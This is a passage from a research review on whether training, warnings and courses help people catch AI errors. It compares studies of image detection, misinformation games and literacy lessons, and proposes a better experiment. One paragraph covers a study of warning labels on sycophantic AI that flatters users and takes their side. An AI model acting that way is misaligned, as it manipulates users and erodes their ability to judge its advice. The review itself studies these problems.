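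None of these studies tests whether people trained with AI later miss more of its errors than people trained without it. Training with AI could make people better or worse at catching them. A junior analyst who has always had AI write the market reports may not find a 14% growth figure odd, but may have seen AI invent enough surveys to look up every title. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI for several months, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong AI output and count both the errors they catch and the correct output they wrongly flag.

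## Whether teaching people how AI fails helps them catch it

Training staff to catch AI mistakes can mean at least four things. The table shows what each would involve for the analyst with the heat-pump report.

| Kind of training | What the analyst learns | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | To ask the AI for a source for every figure | How many errors the draft contains |
| General warning | That AI makes mistakes | Whether to check, and how readily to reject |
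| Specific failures | That AI invents surveys and omits caveats | Where to look |
| Practice with feedback | Which practice claims were wrong, after judging each one | Discernment and the threshold |

Lessons in prompting don't teach people to check the AI's answers. The BCG consultants who got an overview of how to use GPT-4 did no better on the brand case than those who didn't. Many courses mix several kinds of training, so a good result rarely shows which part worked.

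### Intelligence analysts and AI-generated images

The clearest evidence that a short course can help people recognize AI-generated content comes from a study of images. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts in 2024. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, took a 30-minute course, and then judged 40 more. The images came from a set of 47 real photographs, each paired with an AI-generated image of a similar scene, and three additional AI-generated images.

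An expert taught the course remotely, using 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of flaw:

- impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands
- an artificial style, such as waxy skin
- objects that could not work
- broken laws of physics, such as inconsistent shadows
- scenes that make no cultural or historical sense

The real photographs contained ordinary flaws, such as compression artifacts, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI. In the table's terms, this training was mainly instruction in specific failures, with a little practice.

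Discernment (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Analysts' threshold (c) for calling an image AI-generated fell by 0.12, a small change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Greater suspicion alone would have lowered the threshold without raising discernment.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real photographs. These figures don't measure the effect of the course. The researchers split the images into two sets and gave them to two groups of analysts in opposite orders. The table shows each group's accuracy, calculated from the paper's estimates.

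| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (first group) | 78% (second group) |
| Set B | 68% (second group) | 73% (first group) |

The paper's 9 points is the difference between the second group's 10-point improvement and the first group's one-point improvement. But both groups took the course, and the second improved more because it moved from the harder set to the easier one.

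When the same images are compared before and after the course, accuracy rose by 6 points on Set A and 5 on Set B, or about 5.5 on average. By the same calculation, analysts caught about 8 points more of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about 3 points fewer of the real ones. These changes match the reported shifts in d′ and c, so the results still support better discernment. However, most of the improvement came from catching AI-generated images, whereas Kamali and colleagues attribute it mainly to recognising real ones.

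No group judged both sets without taking the course, so practice on the first 40 images may explain part of the gain. The analysts took the second test right after the course, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training improved accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real ones by five. Overall accuracy would still rise if half of the faces were fake. If only one in 50 were fake, the training would produce about 12 extra false alarms for each extra fake caught.

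### Why pictures may be a poor guide to text

An AI-generated picture can contain visible signs that AI made it, such as a chair seat that floats above its legs. After the course, one analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Anyone who knows what a chair looks like can spot this error once they think to look for it.

A false growth figure has no equivalent flaw, since 14% looks as ordinary as 4%. Some text errors leave visible traces, such as the references that listed their author as "Firstname Lastname". A course could teach people in minutes to spot those, but they are the errors that software and careful readers already find most easily.

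The analysts also had a different task from a consultant checking an AI draft, because they had to decide whether AI had made an image. The consultant already knows that AI wrote the draft and still needs to find out whether it is right, since AI-generated text can be accurate or inaccurate.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a neuroimaging experiment, offers a possible reason why text is harder. People trying to detect hallucinated content did not show the brain activity that usually accompanies noticing an anomaly. The paper suggests that fluent, coherent hallucinations may not trigger the mental processes involved in checking facts. The absence of a brain signal is weak evidence on its own, but the idea is consistent with the case of the specialists who missed invented citations in answers about their own papers.

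### Games about fake news

Researchers have spent longer studying how to train people to spot false news than AI errors, and they disagree about whether this training makes people better at telling true news from false or just more suspicious. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players encounter common techniques for producing misinformation. The designers hoped that a weak dose of manipulation would protect people against the real thing, as a vaccine does. In early experiments, players rated fake news as less reliable after playing than before.

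Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. Because participants had rated each news item on a scale, the researchers could measure discernment by the area under the curve (AUC), without assuming that true and fake items follow equally wide bell curves.

When the true and fake items were comparable, people who played the games called more of both false and got no better at telling them apart. Four other teams then repeated one of the original experiments with more true posts and found that *Bad News* reduced belief in true posts about as much as in false ones.

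Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that this doesn't necessarily mean players needed less doubt before rejecting a headline. A game could produce the same results by making every headline look more manipulative. Either way, they argue, rejecting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. One of their examples is someone who refuses a vaccine because they distrust sound evidence.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues replied in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. The group includes Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers behind the games. They found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

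Van der Linden has a stake in that answer, but the larger analysis has far more data and separates discernment from suspicion, as the critics had asked. It also covers videos and many more experiments, so both results could be right about the studies they include. The choice of test items may also matter. If the fake headlines in a test are lurid and the true ones are dull, players can score well by learning to distrust lurid headlines. They would lose that advantage when fake and true headlines look alike.

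Whether training improves discernment may depend on feedback. In later experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, players who also did exercises with feedback were better at telling real news from false than players who only played. Most of the extra gain came from recognising real news, which blanket skepticism leads people to reject more often, along with false news.

There is little evidence that any of this lasts. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved discernment in the United States by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

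### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A general warning is the easiest kind of training to provide, since organisations can add one to any chatbot. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Of the 18 studies in their main table, only two examined skepticism itself. Most recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so a warning that raised doubts without changing decisions would appear to have had no effect.

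*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT's own warning. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three written cases. After each answer, they read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for a different diagnosis. Some also saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Blanchard and colleagues reported that the warning did not change how students used the advice.

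In the trial, a warning did not make people more likely to reject advice. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never plainly wrong, and the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

Stronger encouragement to distrust AI doesn't seem to help either. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reported by the German research centre TRR 318, people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse during the session. Telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

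More detailed warnings can change what people think of an AI without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on AI that flatters its users and takes their side. Labels that described this behaviour and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but none of the labels made people less susceptible to its advice. One explanation in the paper is that labels may give people a false sense of understanding the system, which earlier research has linked to greater reliance. The result may not apply to warnings about factual errors, since people may resist warnings about flattery because they enjoy it.

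Warnings about a particular answer seem to help more. In the small pilot *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions using AI output that contained no hallucinations, a few, or many.

| Hallucinations in the AI output | Correct with tailored warnings | Correct with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Few | 89% | 64% |
| Many | 81% | 56% |

The study shows no sign that the warnings made people reject sound output, but this effect would be unlikely to show up on questions that everyone gets right. The paper also claims that its results are statistically significant "despite the small sample size", which is more than a pilot can support.

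Even if the gain is real, the person may not have learned anything. A tailored warning requires a system that can already identify doubtful answers, and the person loses that help when they switch to a tool without it. Search results also help only while they are supplied. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that supplying web search results helped people detect hallucinations, though they thought less of the AI afterwards. Supplying search results may be a better use of an employer's money than a course, provided the results are reliable. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to evaluate misinformation made people more likely to believe it.

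### Lessons on how language models work

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

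| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 51% | 44% |
| Rejected right advice | 37% | 19% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The small rise in rejections of wrong advice could easily be chance, but the rise in rejections of right advice was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The last two rows, calculated from the group averages, show that discernment and the threshold both fell. With so few students, the fall in discernment may not be real, but there is no sign of a gain.

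Students who spent longer considering advice rejected it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong advice usually didn't find the right answer themselves. In 69 such cases, they chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), even though the researchers had removed ChatGPT's wrong answer from the options. That is little better than guessing. The lesson warned students that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics without teaching them the mathematics they needed to solve the problems.

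Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance on AI. Many of these experiments used simulated AI systems that were not language models, and people may trust a chatbot's fluent explanation more than a bare prediction.

A longer and more practical course did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot.

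Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers, though the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a weak prompt | 49% | 33% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 26% | 21% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a weak prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final mark, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

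The workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct. In choosing prompts, their d′ was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the others, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils more with acting on the problems they noticed than with noticing them. The largest difference in the table, which is for follow-up questions, supports this.

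The d′ here measures how well pupils told good prompts from weak ones, which is a different skill from telling true answers from false ones. Whole classes attended or missed the workshop depending on their timetable, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less keen than the rest, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

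### Doctors after 20 hours of training

Schoolchildren know little about the subjects in these tests, so a course might work better for people who can already recognise a wrong answer. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower than the group given sound suggestions.

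The loss was 14 percentage points, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), KAUST's announcement of a talk about this research. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, describes a comparison with error-free AI advice, although the announcement describes one with physicians working unaided. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

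Twenty hours of training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from the AI's mistakes. It may still have helped, but every participant had taken the programme, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with.

KAUST says that an AI literacy course improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The figure probably comes from a trial that Akhtar et al. (2025) preregistered in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. In that trial, all the doctors were to take at least ten hours of training, and only some would then have access to ChatGPT. If that is the source, the 27.5 points measure how much ChatGPT helps trained doctors, not how much the training helps.

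### The experiments side by side

Changes are percentage-point differences between people who had the training or warning and people who did not, except that Kamali and colleagues compared judgements before and after the course.

| Study | People | Wrong output rejected | Sound output rejected | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 32 intelligence analysts | About +8 (AI-generated images) | About −3 (real photographs) | None |
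| *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* | 186 medical students | No plainly wrong advice | No plainly right advice | None |
| *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* | Small pilot group | +25 (correct answers) | No sign of a change | None |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students | +7, not significant | +18 | None |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils | +15 (weak prompts) | +5, not significant (good prompts) | Two days |
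| NEJM Clinician | 44 physicians | No untrained group | No untrained group | Not applicable |

Only the last of these tested qualified experts on errors in their own field, and it can't show how training affected them. None of the experiments with language models gave people repeated practice at judging claims, with feedback on each verdict.

Practice might not be the best method. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Geissler and colleagues that compared several ways of teaching people to spot AI-generated images, and showing examples of the flaws worked better than practice with feedback. But the flaws in an image are visible once somebody points them out, whereas for text, feedback may be the only way for reviewers to learn which of their doubts were justified.

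The share of practice claims that are wrong would also matter. If half are wrong, people may return to work expecting far more errors than they will encounter and flag too many claims. If very few are wrong, feedback can make people reluctant to flag anything, as it did in the research on rare targets.

### Whether training can replace knowledge of the subject

Teaching people about specific failures is the most promising kind of instruction for those who already have an AI draft to review. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors better and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A checklist similarly helped scientists notice invented citations. In both cases, people learned where to look and could judge what they found.

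A lesson on invented sources could be enough for the heat-pump analyst to catch the invented survey. A lesson on omissions would help less with the missing subsidy. It might prompt a newcomer to ask a colleague or read about the market, but the newcomer would still need the colleague or the reading to learn about the subsidy.

Kamali and colleagues' results weakly suggest that training can replace some experience when the clues are visible. Analysts with no background in digital forensics judged 63% of the images correctly before a half-hour course and 72% after it, close to the 74% that analysts with more than a year of forensics experience scored before the course. The experienced analysts gained only two points. However, each group had only about ten people, and low scorers tend to do better on a second test even if they learn nothing.

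For text, the available evidence favours subject knowledge. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI advice and rejecting misleading advice. The correlation was 0.37, so programming knowledge accounted for about 14% of the variation between students. This support is modest, because the desire to think hard had an almost identical correlation and may overlap with knowledge.

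The image course raised d′ by 0.36, while the gap between radiologists and other doctors in the chest X-ray experiment was about 0.9. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a half-hour course would have to work considerably better on text than it did on images to close a similar gap.

Suppose the course worked equally well on Reviewer B, the weakest of the three invented reviewers, and raised B's d′ from 0.84 to 1.20. Assume also that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and that each reviewer uses the best threshold. When a fifth of the claims are wrong, B would catch 73% of errors instead of 66%. When only 2% are wrong, B would catch 7% instead of almost none, while Reviewer A would catch 45%. The course would be worth half an hour of B's time, but a manager would still want A to read the report.

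### A test that would settle it

Researchers could test whether this training helps by randomly assigning both novices and experts to one of two lessons of equal length. One would cover specific AI failures, with practice and feedback, and the other would cover prompting. The experts might be analysts with ten years in energy markets, and the novices new graduates at the same firm. The prompting lesson would control for the possibility that any course on AI makes people more attentive.

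Everyone would then review AI-written market reports in which most claims are sound and some contain planted errors. The errors should include wrong figures, invented sources, real sources that don't support the claim, and missing caveats. To count false alarms about omissions, the researchers could give some reviewers a passage with its caveat and others the same passage without it. A reviewer who says something is missing from the complete version has raised a false alarm.

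The researchers would report both error rates for each kind of error, and record what people looked up and whether they corrected the mistake. They would also need far more people than most of these experiments had. If d′ varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of about 0.6, they would need roughly 45 people per group to detect a gain of 0.36 reliably, and roughly 90 per group to test whether novices gain that much more than experts.

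The same people should review new reports six months later without a refresher, because the BMJ's peer reviewers had lost the benefit of their training by then. The new reports should come from a newer AI system, since a course on last year's failures may teach people to look for mistakes that the AI no longer makes.

If trained novices caught the invented survey but still didn't notice the missing subsidy, the course would have taught them where to look without replacing knowledge of the market. If they also noticed the missing subsidy about as often as untrained experts, without asking for more caveats in reports that were already complete, a firm could reasonably let them review the work alone.
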